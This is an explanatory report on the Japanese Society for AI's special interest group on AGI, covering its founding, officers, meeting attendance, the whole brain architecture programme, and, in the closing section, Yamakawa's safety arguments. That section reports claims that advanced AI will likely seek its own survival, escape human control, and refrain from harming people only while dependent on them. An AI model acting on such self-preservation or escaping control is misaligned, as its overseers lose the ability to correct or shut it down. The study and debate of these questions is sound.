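# The JSAI Special Interest Group on AGI and Japan's AGI Research Community

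## What is SIG-AGI, and how did it start?

The Special Interest Group on Artificial General Intelligence (SIG-AGI, 汎用人工知能研究会) is a small research group within the Japanese Society for Artificial Intelligence (JSAI, 人工知能学会), Japan's main learned society for AI. It began in 2015, meets about three times a year and posts its papers online for anyone to read. Its chair is Hiroshi Yamakawa, who in 2015 became head of the Whole Brain Architecture Initiative (WBAI, 全脳アーキテクチャ・イニシアティブ), a non-profit that promotes AGI modelled on the brain.

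When SIG-AGI (2015) announced its founding symposium, it defined AGI as AI with a sufficiently wide range of application and a strong ability to generalise, as humans have. To generalise here means to apply what one has learned to new cases. SIG-AGI (2026) used almost the same words to announce its 32nd meeting. The definition does not specify how wide "sufficiently wide" is or how to test for it. That vagueness is useful to a group that wants to hear from neuroscientists, philosophers and lawyers as well as programmers.

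The opposite of AGI is "narrow" AI, built for one task. Ben Goertzel, then chair of the international AGI Society, explained the difference in a September 2015 talk in Tokyo, covered by Dentsu-ho's *The Grand Hypothesis of "Singularity"* (2015). People have to program a narrow system for a particular problem, and Goertzel considered the self-driving cars of the day narrow. A general system could handle problems its programmers had not foreseen, so it might learn to drive trucks and motorcycles as well as cars. On this view, even a large collection of narrow systems would not be AGI.

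JSAI covers much more than AGI. At the end of March 2026, it had 6,085 individual members, including 956 students, and 30 special interest groups on topics from finance to medicine (JSAI, 2026). It sorts these groups into three types. Type 1 groups each cover a specific field and distribute their meeting papers in book form. Type 2 groups, including SIG-AGI, let the organisers run their own activities so that they can respond quickly when a field moves fast. Type 3 groups have a set goal and a time limit. The numbers do not rank the groups, but a group's type affects who holds copyright in its papers. Under JSAI's *Copyright Rules for Papers Submitted to Special Interest Groups* (2017), authors in type 1 groups normally transfer copyright to JSAI, while authors in type 2 groups keep it.

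### From Oxford to a recognised group

Yamakawa came to AGI from industry. *Activity Report for 2019* (Shimizu, 2019) lists a physics degree, a doctorate in electronic engineering from the University of Tokyo in 1992, and then 22 years at Fujitsu Laboratories. Yamakawa told Ono (2015), in *What Happens When Artificial Intelligence Surpasses Humanity?*, that the interest in AI began with graduate work on reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and reward. At Fujitsu, Yamakawa worked on joining and stacking several neural networks, hoping to build something as creative as a human brain. From about 2007, Yamakawa also took part in a project with the research institute RIKEN that studied intuition through neuroscience experiments on shogi, or Japanese chess.

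In 2012 Yamakawa attended AGI-12, the fifth in a series of international conferences on AGI, which Goertzel chaired in Oxford. According to Dentsu-ho, this led Yamakawa to start AGI activities in Japan. An unofficial circle then formed in Japan, mainly to survey the published literature on AGI. Yamakawa and Ryutaro Ichise, of the National Institute of Informatics in Tokyo, did most of the work of turning it into a recognised group.

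A separate line of activity, more concerned with the brain, began a little later, in the summer of 2013. Yamakawa started discussing with Yuji Ichisugi, of the National Institute of Advanced Industrial Science and Technology, and Yutaka Matsuo, of the University of Tokyo, whether advances in deep learning and neuroscience had made brain-like AI feasible. (Deep learning trains neural networks with many layers to find useful features in data on their own.) At the end of that year the three opened a public study group on "whole brain architecture", the plan to build AGI by connecting machine-learning modules the way brain regions are connected.

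Nobuo Kawakami, chairman of the media company Dwango, came to the study group's third meeting and took an interest in the idea. Yamakawa told Ono that this was the origin of Dwango's AI laboratory, which opened in November 2014 with Yamakawa as director.

Both lines gained formal status in 2015, within about two months of each other. The study group's founders incorporated WBAI as a non-profit in August. JSAI included a two-part session on AGI in its annual conference in May and recognised SIG-AGI in September. So neither SIG-AGI nor WBAI grew out of the other, though Yamakawa was the main link between them.

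The founding symposium took place on 30 September 2015 at the National Institute of Informatics. It was free and lasted an hour and 45 minutes. Goertzel lectured for most of that time on embodiment, covering how much an AGI would gain from having a body and whether that body should be a robot or a figure in a virtual world. Ichise then spoke for 15 minutes on the state of AGI research. The day before, Goertzel and Yamakawa had both spoken at a sold-out event that drew more than 600 people. The event was about the "singularity", the idea that AI will at some point improve itself beyond human control or understanding. Public excitement about the subject was therefore already high, and the group added a regular place to present papers.

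The first ordinary meeting, in December, included a paper by Arisa Ema, who researches science and society. Ema (2015), in *Artificial General Intelligence*, argued that AGI could affect people's values and ways of living, so researchers should involve many kinds of people from the earliest stage and begin managing and communicating risks before any crisis. The group has since described its scope as ranging from the technology of AGI to its effects on society.

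### The Dwango laboratory, WBAI and the group's officers

In its first year, the Dwango laboratory served more as a meeting place for AGI researchers than as a large research operation. Yamakawa told Ono that the laboratory was founded to help leave behind AI useful to the next generation. Its known staff overlapped heavily with the people already mentioned. Yamakawa was the director, Naoya Arakawa was a researcher, and Ichisugi and Matsuo were visiting researchers.

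Yamakawa's directorship lasted until 2019. In *Nobuo Kawakami Steps Down as Kadokawa Dwango President*, Ressler (2019) reported that Kawakami stepped down as president of the parent company, Kadokawa Dwango, in February of that year and left Dwango's board during a restructuring. Kawakami's interest had started the laboratory, but Ressler did not mention the laboratory, and the timing alone is weak evidence that the two departures were connected. That summer Yamakawa joined Matsuo's laboratory at the University of Tokyo to work on world models, which are a system's internal models of its surroundings. Yamakawa had also been editor-in-chief at JSAI from 2016 to 2018.

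WBAI was meant to outlast any single company's support. Yamakawa told Ono that it would promote the brain-based approach in the public interest, build a community of researchers across AI, neuroscience, cognitive science and machine learning, and do some basic research and development itself. It sought companies and other organisations as supporting members. It held its first hackathon in September 2015, and the winning students went to a conference on brain-inspired AI in Lyon that November.

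The group's officer lists show how the same people moved between these bodies. The middle column comes from JSAI's *2024 Annual General Meeting* (2024), which covers fiscal 2023, the year ending March 2024.

| Office | September 2015 | Fiscal 2023 | March 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chair | Hiroshi Yamakawa (Dwango laboratory) | Ryutaro Ichise (National Institute of Informatics) | Hiroshi Yamakawa (WBAI) |
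| Lead secretary | Ryutaro Ichise (National Institute of Informatics) | Hiroshi Yamakawa (WBAI) | Rafal Rzepka (Hokkaido University) |
| Secretaries | Naoya Arakawa (Dwango laboratory), Satoru Shimada (ZMP) | Naoya Arakawa (WBAI), Satoru Shimada (Aerosense), Rafal Rzepka (Hokkaido University) | Naoya Arakawa (WBAI), Satoru Shimada (Aerosense), Kotaro Funakoshi (Institute of Science Tokyo) |

Two of the four officers in 2015, Yamakawa and Arakawa, came from the Dwango laboratory. Both were among the five officers in 2026, by then listed under WBAI. Shimada has also been an officer throughout. Ichise, who had swapped positions with Yamakawa by fiscal 2023, is the only one of the original four no longer listed.

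The close overlap of people extends to the research. At the group's 25th meeting, in November 2023, seven authors presented a technical roadmap for completing a whole brain architecture, and six of them listed WBAI as an affiliation. But the group's formal tie is to JSAI, which publishes its papers and whose board votes each year on every group's organisation, plans and budget. In JSAI's report for fiscal 2023, the closest thing to an institutional link with WBAI is an endorsement of WBAI's eighth symposium, one of 29 outside events JSAI endorsed that year. WBAI probably influences the group through Yamakawa and Arakawa, but it has no authority over it.

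### How a meeting works

JSAI expects its groups to meet two to four times a year, and SIG-AGI has averaged about three. In recent years it has usually met in August, in late autumn or December, and in March. The second of these is part of JSAI's joint meeting, where many of its groups gather at one site. SIG-AGI's 32nd meeting, on 19 March 2026, came a little over ten years after its first and appears to be the latest with a public programme.

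That meeting illustrates the format. It ran for one afternoon at the Institute of Science Tokyo and on Zoom, and anyone who registered by the day before could attend for free. An invited speaker, Roy Siegelmann of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, had 45 minutes. After that, long talks had 30 minutes each and short talks had 15. The subjects included an AI interviewer for training job-seekers, the firing patterns of simulated neurons, a programming language designed for automatic program synthesis, and a patent-law practitioner's proposal for certifying AGI.

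SIG-AGI has a light organisation. In *SIG-AGI-28 @ SIGAIs 2024* (2024), Rzepka described chairing a session of the 28th meeting alone, for both the room and the online audience, while also being one of the speakers. Yamakawa then moderated a panel on "AI Scientist", the idea of having AI carry out research.

JSAI forbids unauthorised recording of its groups' meetings, so the papers are the main record of what was presented. They appear on J-STAGE, a Japanese platform for journals and proceedings, on the day of the meeting and are free to read.

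### What the papers are worth

J-STAGE classes these papers as research or technical reports. Neither JSAI's account of its groups nor the group's own announcements mention refereeing, and papers that appear on the day of the talk can't have been revised in response to the discussion. It seems safest to treat them as working papers. They include early versions of work that could pass review elsewhere, as well as work that probably could not.

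The ten papers in JSAI's *The 31st SIG-AGI* (2025) cover most of that range. Ordinary laboratory studies are at one end. Den Zuchi and Ken Kaneiwa worked on textual entailment, the task of judging whether one text follows from another, with only a few labelled examples. Existing methods compare the premise with one candidate answer at a time. Theirs also shows the system the competing answers, so that it can learn what separates them, and it beat the earlier method on average accuracy across benchmark question-answering datasets. Yuji Kobayashi and Katsuhide Fujita trained a negotiating agent from stored data to avoid having to build a simulator for it to practise in.

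Arakawa's contributions are more modest in scale and closer to the group's original purpose. One, in the same batch, is an agent that watches one or two figures move about a screen, reads a running commentary, and learns to describe the movements itself. It shifts its gaze from figure to figure, as a person would, and predicts each word from the previous word and what it sees. Twenty-one months earlier, in JSAI's *The 26th SIG-AGI* (2024), Arakawa had reported a simpler agent that moved its eyes and a cursor among shapes. These are toy environments and the agents are far from AGI, but they show Arakawa working step by step on how language connects to things in view and reporting the progress to the group.

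Other papers in the batch contain arguments but no experiments. Masaharu Mizumoto, for example, argues that AI development lacks a proper concept of normativity. Mizumoto defines normativity as the possibility of being in error and distinguishes it from following a rule. Tomohiro Inoue argues on economic grounds that Japan needs its own AGI, because countries that import it could stagnate. Yamakawa's own paper, on attempts to control AI, does include numbers, but presents them as provisional and bases them on three to five historical cases.

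At the other extreme is a paper by Hideto Ishihara on the "fundamental theory of information technology". Its abstract invokes a "kami concept" (*kami* are Japanese deities or spirits) and a conjecture from mathematical analysis, but reports no result that a reader could check. A refereed conference would very likely have rejected it. The group's openness allows this paper to appear alongside the entailment study, and also lets in patent specialists and philosophers with something worth hearing, but it means that readers cannot treat inclusion in the proceedings as a sign of quality.

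JSAI screens its groups' papers only after they are presented, through an annual award. The groups nominate papers, and a steering committee and the board choose the winners. For fiscal 2025, JSAI gave 24 awards out of 521 papers. One went to SIG-AGI-032-05, which describes a model from the Institute of Science Tokyo that generates language and actions together as two parallel streams. The brain architecture roadmap won the same award for fiscal 2023, when JSAI gave 19. Officers of SIG-AGI co-wrote both papers. Funakoshi worked on the newer one, and Yamakawa and Arakawa worked on the roadmap. This is relevant because nominations start within each group, though in a group this small the officers are also some of its most active researchers.

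### How many people come

JSAI's yearly reports list contributed and invited talks separately, along with attendance. The table shows six recent meetings, and the figures for the 29th come from JSAI (2025).

| Meeting | Date | Setting | Contributed + invited talks | Attendance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24th | 8 August 2023 | Online | 5+1 | 106 |
| 25th | 25 November 2023 | Joint meeting | 8+1 | 140 |
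| 29th | 17 March 2025 | Own meeting | 7+0 | 48 |
| 30th | 1 August 2025 | Own meeting | 5+1 | 34 |
| 31st | 1 December 2025 | Joint meeting | 10+0 | 177 |
| 32nd | 19 March 2026 | Own meeting | 6+1 | 34 |

The 26th meeting is missing because JSAI had no attendance figure for it. The 27th and 28th are missing because JSAI's entries for them probably contain a copying error. They repeat the talks and attendance of the 24th and 25th exactly, and the entry for the 28th has eight contributed talks, while JSAI's table for that year's joint meeting has six.

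When it meets on its own, the group now draws about 34 people, roughly a fifth of its audience at the joint meeting. That is a small audience but not unusual for JSAI. In fiscal 2025 the group on knowledge-sharing networks had 14 people at one meeting and 8 at the other, while the finance group had 201 and 281. SIG-AGI's 21 contributed papers that year were 4% of the total across all 30 groups, close to an even share.

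SIG-AGI stands out at the joint meeting, where its attendance of 177 in December 2025 was the highest of the 18 participating groups, just ahead of the 172 for the group on fundamental problems in AI. Many of the other figures are round numbers and look like organisers' estimates, so a lead of five means little, but the group was clearly among the best attended. People who have already come for something else seem quite willing to attend an AGI session, and far fewer make a separate trip for one. The joint meeting has grown faster than the group's audience there. Attendance at SIG-AGI's session was equal to about 18% of all registrations in 2023 (140 against 757) and 13% in 2025 (177 against 1,372).

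The fall in attendance from 106 at the online meeting of August 2023 to 34 two years later is harder to interpret. The 2023 figure may have been an unusual peak, because online meetings are easier to join and curiosity about ChatGPT was intense that summer. The subject had not gone out of favour within JSAI, which put a drawing of the group on the cover of its January 2025 magazine, with a print run of 6,300. Rzepka showed the drawing, by the manga artist Shun Iwasawa, in *SIG-AGI JSAI Magazine cover* (2025).

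## How was AGI to be built from the brain, and what did language models change?

Whole brain architecture rests on the hypothesis that engineers can reproduce what the brain does by combining machine-learning modules that each have a well-defined function and correspond to one part of the brain. Yamakawa (2021), in *The whole brain architecture approach*, expected this to produce an AGI with abilities similar to or greater than a person's.

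Yamakawa's main reason for copying the brain's layout was to narrow the search for a design. Many researchers hoped to reach AGI by combining deep learning with other computational mechanisms, but there were so many possible combinations that trial and error looked hopeless, and automated search needed more computing power than anyone could easily get. The brain is the one working example of general intelligence, so copying its layout would rule out most of the options, though Yamakawa accepted that a machine need not obey biological limits. A brain-like layout was also a milestone that researchers with different theories might agree on.

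According to the University of Tokyo's *Standardising a Method for Developing Human-like AGI by Reference to the Brain* (2021), several years of work had also shown that few people know both neuroscience and software, that there are too many findings for any one person to design from, and that designers need to choose the right level of detail. Yamakawa's answer was a shared blueprint, the brain reference architecture (BRA), which neuroscientists would write and programmers would build from. Tadahiro Taniguchi, Yamakawa and colleagues pointed out in *A Whole Brain Probabilistic Generative Model* (2021) that separating design from implementation lets many teams work on one large system.

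### From anatomy to working software

The blueprint starts with the brain information flow (BIF), a directed graph of the brain's anatomy. Its nodes are "circuits", which can be as large as the whole visual cortex. The smallest is a "uniform circuit", a population of mostly similar neurons in one brain region. The graph's links are bundles of axons, the fibres that carry signals between circuits.

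Yamakawa took this lower limit from software design. When one component of a program passes a value to another, the value has to represent the same quantity in both. A receiving neuron biochemically recognises the type of neuron that contacts it, so a uniform circuit can plausibly represent one variable. A coarser map, with "the hippocampus" as a single node, would be too vague to reproduce behaviour. Modelling the chemistry inside each neuron would make the system much harder to design, and it would need more computing power to run.

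On top of the map goes the hypothetical component diagram (HCD), a guess about what each circuit computes, drawn as an ordinary software diagram. Yamakawa's example is the basal ganglia, structures deep in the brain that help select actions. In a well-known theory they carry out actor-critic reinforcement learning, where an "actor" chooses actions and a "critic" predicts how much reward will follow. After each action the system computes an error:

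δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

Here r is the reward just received, V(s) and V(s′) are the critic's predictions before and after the action, and γ discounts later rewards. A positive δ means the outcome was better than predicted, so the system becomes more likely to repeat the action.

In the BIF for this region, one node is a population of neurons in the striatum and another is a population in the substantia nigra that releases dopamine. The HCD describes the same circuit by function, so a programmer can build it without knowing the anatomy. The striatal population becomes the component that calculates the value of actions, the dopamine population becomes the component that calculates δ, and the dopamine pathway becomes the connection that carries δ.

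For most of the brain no such theory was available. Yamakawa therefore proposed the structure-constrained interface decomposition (SCID) method, which derives an HCD from the BIF in three steps:

1. The designer maps the anatomy of a region, settles on the overall function it performs, and confirms that at least one component diagram could turn its inputs into its outputs.
2. The designer lists as many ways as possible of dividing that function among the region's circuits, given how they connect.
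3. The designer rejects any candidate that conflicts with findings from neuroscience, psychology, evolution or development.

For the basal ganglia, step 2 might produce one diagram in which the striatum calculates δ and another in which the dopamine neurons do. Step 3 would favour the second, because experimenters have recorded dopamine neurons firing much as δ predicts.

SCID is attractive because it can be applied widely across the brain. Experimenters usually work out what neurons do by correlating their activity with something outside the brain, as with "place cells" that fire at a particular location. That works in relatively few areas, whereas anatomists have mapped connections across almost the entire brain, at least in rodents. But anatomy alone rarely determines a single diagram. The rejections in step 3 depend on other evidence, and where that is thin, several incompatible diagrams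 will survive. Yamakawa's rules allow for this by letting the database accept contradictory HCDs as long as each passes inspection. This avoids ruling out the right answer too early but also narrows the search less.

Programmers then build the system with simple rule-based stand-ins for all the components and replace these one by one with components that learn. To check how closely the program matches the brain, they compare its wiring with the BIF, each component's behaviour with the HCD, and each component's activity with that of real neurons. In the basal ganglia example, the component for δ should become active when dopamine neurons do. They also test the whole program's performance, and could disable part of it to see whether the effect resembles that of a brain injury.

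AGI would still require merging programs made for different tasks, which in 2021 was planned but not yet done. If two teams have each built a component for the same brain circuit, the map shows that these are the components to merge. Developers can then keep the more faithful version or design a new one with the strengths of both.

### How far the hippocampus got

Researchers have applied much of this process to the hippocampal formation, which supports memory and navigation. The first HCD made with SCID, in 2020, placed path integration (keeping track of one's position from one's own movements) in the entorhinal cortex, next to the hippocampus. In *Hippocampal formation-inspired probabilistic generative model*, Akira Taniguchi, Fukawa and Yamakawa (2021) then used a BRA to develop a model that can be implemented in software. A probabilistic generative model represents how hidden causes,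 such as one's location, give rise to what one observes.

A paper on implementing and testing a hippocampus-based model followed at JSAI's 2023 conference, according to the University of Tokyo's publication list, *Brain-Inspired Intelligence*. The list also includes a July 2024 data paper on distal CA1, a part of the hippocampus. In November 2025, Akira Taniguchi's *From Whole-Brain Architecture to General-Purpose Intelligent Robots* presented examples of BRA-based models and their use in robots as steps towards a model of the whole brain.

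This is real progress and shows that people other than Yamakawa can use the method, but it took about five years and centred on one of the best-studied parts of the brain. Functions that span many regions turned out to be harder. *Brain-consistent architecture for imagination* (Yamakawa, Fukawa and colleagues, 2024) acknowledged that the existing SCID method was of limited use for this purpose. Yamakawa and colleagues had already proposed a "function-oriented" version in 2023 for reverse-engineering a wide range of regions.

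### BriCA and the hackathons

The plan depended on many teams, so it also needed software to join their work. In 2015 Takahashi, Itaya and colleagues, from RIKEN, Keio University, the Dwango laboratory and the company Open Collector, described BriCA (Brain-inspired Computing Architecture), a platform for connecting any number of machine-learning modules and running them together. They designed it with the brain in mind, where many parts work at their own pace instead of one step after another as in an ordinary program.

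WBAI's hackathons, which began in September 2015, let students and other outsiders join in. Yamakawa and Masayoshi Nakamura, also of Dwango, worked on a learning environment built with a game engine, where developers could test an agent without a physical robot. Their 2016 talk, subtitled "Toward Democratic AGI", was one of ten in two sessions on whole brain architecture at that year's conference of the Asia Pacific Neural Network Society (APNNS). Another of the ten was on BriCA.

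By 2021, Yamakawa was listing BriCA as one of several possible platforms, alongside general deep-learning tools such as PyTorch and TensorFlow. WBAI's community work had also moved towards the blueprint. WBAI published a design guide and a manual for preparing BRA data, and revised both in 2024. It held its second international workshop in February 2025, during a hackathon run by a research programme on the biology of behaviour change. Yamakawa (2025) explained in *The 2nd International Whole Brain Architecture Workshop* that the aim was to share BRA data as standard design specifications.

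### Is the brain too poorly understood to copy?

The main objection to this programme is that its blueprint may leave too much open to guide a design, and Yamakawa's 2021 paper contains much of the evidence for this. Neuroscientists had described operating principles for only a few brain regions. They had a comprehensive count of neurons by region for mice, but not for humans. The BIF mainly used human data for the neocortex and often filled in the rest from rodents and other primates, so Yamakawa called it "chimeric".

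Neural recording methods are improving from a low base. According to *The state of brain emulation report 2025 launched*, the effective data bandwidth of neural recordings has grown about a hundredfold in two decades, and researchers can now pick out individual spikes in tens of thousands of neurons in larval zebrafish. They still have to trade off how much of the brain they record, how fast they sample and how long they record. These limits hinder whole brain architecture less than projects that try to simulate every neuron, because the BIF needs only a wiring map. They matter more for rejecting wrong HCDs and checking finished software, because both tasks depend on knowing what neurons do.

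Anatomy may not be the best place to start. Shigeo Okabe leads the central part of Japan's digital brain project, which originally set out to rebuild the brain mathematically from anatomical and physiological data. In *The Future of Digital Brain Research at the Core Institute* (Okabe, 2026), he told a government working group in May that the project needed a looser idea of a model, partly because researchers can design models that help predict brain function without basing them on such data. He was talking about predicting the brain, not building AGI, but if prediction doesn't require anatomy, it is hard to see why building AGI would.

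The most serious problem is how quickly other approaches have advanced. Yamakawa's 2021 paper counted OpenAI among the AGI projects that, like whole brain architecture, started around 2015. Developers have since turned language models into general-purpose assistants and agents without copying the brain's wiring. This weakens the search argument, because although the space of possible designs may be as vast as Yamakawa thought, developers found a very productive part of it without using brain anatomy as a guide.

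WBAI's own researchers accept much of this. In *A Study on the Brain-Morphic Software Implementation and Testing System (BITS)*, Yamakawa, Tawatsuji and colleagues (2025) called recent advances in AI remarkable and wrote that their approach "struggles with building large-scale brain-inspired systems". To address this, they proposed BITS, a framework that takes developers from design to several kinds of evaluation. WBAI's researchers are also trying to collect brain data faster. In *A Roadmap for the Datafication of Comprehensive Anatomical Knowledge of the Brain*, Ashihara, Horiguchi and Yamakawa (2024) set out a path towards automating the development of brain-inspired software.

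They argue that modelling the human brain remains important even if other kinds of AI perform well. Yamakawa had suggested in 2021 that a brain-based AI would be easier for people to relate to and could help in studying mental illness. Yamakawa (2024), in *Human-Brain-Like AI as a Bridge Between Superintelligence and Humanity*, added that it might help people and much more capable AI to trust each other. These reasons for wanting a brain-like AGI apply even if it arrives second. They are easier to defend than the claim that the brain is the quickest route, but relying on them means giving up much of the original case. Evidence is also needed that copying the brain's layout makes a system easier to relate to, since language models learned to converse in a human way from text.

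Neuroscience could still be useful to AI in a more limited way. *NeuroAI and Beyond* (2026), which came out of a US National Science Foundation workshop in August 2025, lists three gaps in current AI that principles from neuroscience might help to close: interaction with the physical world, learning that produces brittle systems, and heavy use of energy and data. But engineers can borrow a principle, such as learning at several timescales, without reproducing the brain's connections, so the list supports brain-inspired research in general more than it supports WBAI's blueprint.

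### A goal without a date

Yamakawa's 2021 roadmap has four undated milestones: a BIF for almost the whole brain, HCDs to cover it, integrated software to match, and then a search for AGI by running and testing that software in a virtual environment. Yamakawa warned that something might still be missing when all the parts worked together, and expected any gap to become clear at that stage. Yamakawa, Tawatsuji and colleagues (2023) presented another roadmap to SIG-AGI, *Technology roadmap toward the completion of whole-brain architecture with BRA-driven development*.

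WBAI still pursues this goal. In *WBAI Incentive Award 2026*, Yamakawa (2026) invited nominations in April for contributions to "brain-inspired artificial general intelligence" and announced an 11th symposium for that summer or autumn. The notice included no target date for AGI. The prize was 50,000 yen, a few hundred US dollars, so the award mainly serves to keep the community together.

### What happened to the group's papers

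Language models have changed what people present at SIG-AGI's meetings. The table classifies all 39 papers and talks from five meetings, two before ChatGPT's release and three after. Its sources are JSAI's *The 12th SIG-AGI* (2019), *The 14th SIG-AGI* (2020), *The 24th SIG-AGI* (2023) and *The 28th SIG-AGI* (2024), and SIG-AGI's March 2026 programme.

A paper counts as brain-based if it models part of the brain or designs AI from ideas about how the brain works. It counts as a language-model paper if the researchers study or build on a language model. All remaining papers are labeled "other". The classification relies on abstracts where available, and otherwise on titles and the authors' related work.

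| Meeting | Brain-based | Language models | Other | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 2019 | 3 | 0 | 6 | 9 |
| February 2020 | 5 | 1 | 3 | 9 |
| August 2023 | 0 | 2 | 5 | 7 |
| December 2024 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 7 |
| March 2026 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 7 |

Brain-based papers fell from 8 of 18 at the two earlier meetings to 4 of 21 at the three later ones, while language-model papers rose from 1 of 18 to 8 of 21. The numbers are small and some cases are debatable. Yamakawa used ChatGPT in August 2023 to estimate how hard it would be for AI to sustain itself, but the paper counts here as "other" because ChatGPT was only a tool. Arakawa's paper at the same meeting described an agent for a memory task without mentioning the brain, and could be counted as brain-based. Reclassifying either paper would not reverse the trend. The absence of brain-based papers in August 2023 is probably a quirk of that meeting,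 since the brain architecture roadmap appeared at the next one. Despite the officers' close ties to WBAI, brain-based work made up slightly less than half of the papers at the two earlier meetings combined, though it was a narrow majority in February 2020.

The August 2023 papers on language models examined the models' weaknesses. Motohiro Okaya gave GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, simple addition problems. It got every three-digit sum right but only 60% of the ten-digit ones, and prompting it to add step by step did not help. Okaya suggested that language models might be unable to extract what different cases have in common, as people do when they learn a rule for addition. Current models handle such sums easily, so his test showed a weakness of GPT-4 rather than a lasting limit of language models. At the same meeting, Yoshinori Okajima examined why transformers, the type of network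 behind these models, were poor with numbers.

By December 2024 language models had partly displaced the brain-based programme at the group's meetings. The papers were more about making language models do new things, and researchers from the brain-based side wrote some of them. Takashi Omori, who had co-chaired the 2016 sessions on whole brain architecture, and Yuta Ashihara, a co-author of the BITS paper, worked with Zanwei Wang and Masahiko Osawa to test language models on 14 conversational situations in which a speaker believes something false. The models caught the false belief every time only when a prompt had prepared them to consider that the speaker might be mistaken. The brain-based programme also made use of language models. Omori, Ashihara, Arakawa and Yamakawa had contributed to a 2023 roadmap, listed by the University of Tokyo, for giving language models richer emotional interaction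 based on how the amygdala handles fear and motivation.

### The brain-based work that continued

Arakawa continued to work on a small scale. In 2020 Arakawa surveyed engineering and neuroscience models of planning for use in brain-inspired AI. Arakawa's agent of August 2023 attempted delayed match-to-sample tasks, in which one sees an item and, after a pause, picks its match. The agent recalled sequences of actions that had worked before, and it usually learned the simplest version of the task after hundreds of attempts.

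Yuji Ichisugi, one of the three founders of the whole brain architecture study group, had a more ambitious design centred on the prefrontal cortex, the area behind the forehead associated with planning and reasoning. In *A Concept for a Brain-Inspired AGI Architecture Based on the Reward Maximisation Principle* (2021), he argued that AGI researchers had failed so far because their systems were not specialised enough for the tasks people are good at. In his view, people first need an AGI that can do a job about as well as a person once someone has taught it how.

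*Design of a Brain-Inspired AGI Architecture That Acquires Control Programs for Action, Inference and Dialogue by Reinforcement Learning* (Ichisugi, Takahashi and colleagues, 2025) described the design in detail. The core of the design is a set of learned rules that approximate a function Q(s, g, a), the value of taking action a in situation s while pursuing subgoal g. In each cycle the system perceives its surroundings, finds the rules that fit the situation and subgoal, and carries out the action with the highest value. Reasoning works the same way, because drawing a conclusion is also an action. The system treats an inference rule as good if using it tends to lead to good results later.

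The rules can call one another as subroutines. Changing a light bulb and cutting a branch both require putting up a ladder, so a system that has learned a rule for this in one task can reuse that rule in the other. While placing the ladder, it can also ignore everything that isn't near the ladder.

Ichisugi and colleagues pointed out that their system, like a language model, repeatedly infers a next item, adds it to a memory and searches that memory for what to infer next. The item is a structured proposition in their system and a token, or fragment of text, in a language model. They thought text was too ambiguous to store knowledge reliably and that language models were better at giving plausible answers than at learning logical rules. They also cited a survey for the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence in which 76% of respondents doubted that scaling up current approaches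 would produce AGI.

Some of these criticisms are now outdated. Ichisugi and colleagues relied on tests in which irrelevant details in maths problems lowered the scores of models such as GPT-4o and o1-preview, and they thought adding more data and parameters had already reached its limit. Newer models can solve much harder maths problems. Higher test scores do not settle the objection that language models do not easily keep learning from conversation and reading, because that objection is about how the models work.

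As of May 2025, they had confirmed that the individual components of their own system worked at a basic level but had not yet run the whole architecture. Ichisugi planned to retire at the end of the fiscal year, in March 2026, and hoped that other researchers would fill in the framework. The group's March 2026 meeting included a talk on implementing Pro5Lang in Python. Pro5Lang is the programming language in which the system is meant to write its rules. Hidemoto Nakada of Juntendo University was the talk's lead author, and Ichisugi was a co-author.

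## What have the group's speakers argued about AGI safety?

Yamakawa made the group's main argument about safety, that people will probably lose control of advanced AI and should prepare to live alongside it. In 2017 Yamakawa was more confident that people could stay in charge. In an interview that year for the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on large-scale risks from technology, Yamakawa said that an AI modelled on the brain would be easier to communicate with and easier to give human values, even if it became more intelligent than people (*Understanding Artificial General Intelligence*, 2017).

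In a longer version, the Future of Life Institute's *Full Transcript* (2017), Yamakawa worried most about the number of decision-makers able to destroy humanity. He compared technological progress to moving people with bamboo spears from a large field, where they could not wipe each other out, into a small room with bombs. The people in that room could watch one another if there were ten of them, but not if there were ten billion. In his view, AI increases the danger by helping more people make such weapons, and would increase it further if it became a decision-maker itself.

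Yamakawa suggested using this to calculate a "half-life" for humanity. If N people could each destroy everyone, and each has a small yearly probability p of doing so, the half-life is about ln 2 ÷ (N × p) years. Yamakawa mentioned a model with 10 million people. If each had a one-in-a-billion chance per year (a figure chosen here for illustration), the half-life would be about 69 years. With 100 million people, it would be about 7 years. Yamakawa doubted that the calculation was worth much, because it would also have to include everyone who would try to stop an attack.

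The remedies Yamakawa proposed in 2017 mostly kept people in control. They included a network kill-switch for AI running in the cloud, and a future society of AIs and enhanced humans in which people would still set the basic direction. But Yamakawa also said that intelligence itself seemed worth preserving, and that its survival might one day matter more to people than that of the human race. The later papers develop this idea much further.

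### How long would AI need people?

In August 2023, Yamakawa asked what an AI would need to sustain itself in the physical world. The paper, in JSAI's proceedings of the 24th meeting, considers both an AI that people design to survive and one that comes to seek survival by itself. It lists 21 technical obstacles in six areas, with ChatGPT's estimate of how hard each would be. By these estimates, hardware problems could hold up an AI working alone for more than 100 years, but human help could shorten this considerably.

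These numbers are very weak evidence, because ChatGPT could draw only on what people had written up to September 2021, not on measurements, and had no track record on forecasts of this kind. Differently worded questions might also have produced quite different answers. Yamakawa called the results provisional.

In *Proposing Human Survival Strategy Based on the NAIA Vision*, Yamakawa pointed out that AI still relies on people for maintenance, power and replacement hardware. An AI therefore has a practical reason not to harm them, as long as cooperation makes its own failure less likely. Yamakawa expected this dependence to fade, after which people's safety would depend on the AI's values.

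### Could a superintelligence come to care about people?

In *Possibility of Superintelligence possessing Universal Altruism*, Yamakawa (2024) described two ways a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people, might come to care about all sentient beings. It might develop altruism while securing its own survival within a society, or arrive at it by exploring values for itself. Yamakawa concluded that this was a "realistic and promising prospect".

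Yamakawa defined universal altruism as valuing sentient beings whether or not they are useful to the superintelligence. The survival route is hard to reconcile with this definition. An agent that cooperates in order to survive has a reason to treat useful or dangerous neighbours well, but it loses that reason once people are neither. The exploration route avoids this problem but leaves open why the search should end at altruism.

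A year later, Yamakawa (2025), in *Proposing a Vision for the "Necessary Alliance for Intelligence Advancement"*, made a more cautious argument, which runs roughly as follows:

1. Advanced AI is likely to pursue survival and could escape human control.
2. If such AI could never converge on benevolent values, human efforts would be futile.
3. If it could converge on them under some conditions, human actions could make a good outcome more likely.
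4. People should therefore act as though convergence is possible, while trying to survive until it happens.

Yamakawa called the possibility in step 3 the "benevolent convergence hypothesis". Step 1 relies on instrumental convergence, the thesis that agents with very different goals will seek the same means, such as survival and resources. At an August 2025 panel that SIG-AGI reported on, Yamakawa illustrated this with Stuart Russell's example of a robot that must preserve itself to deliver coffee.

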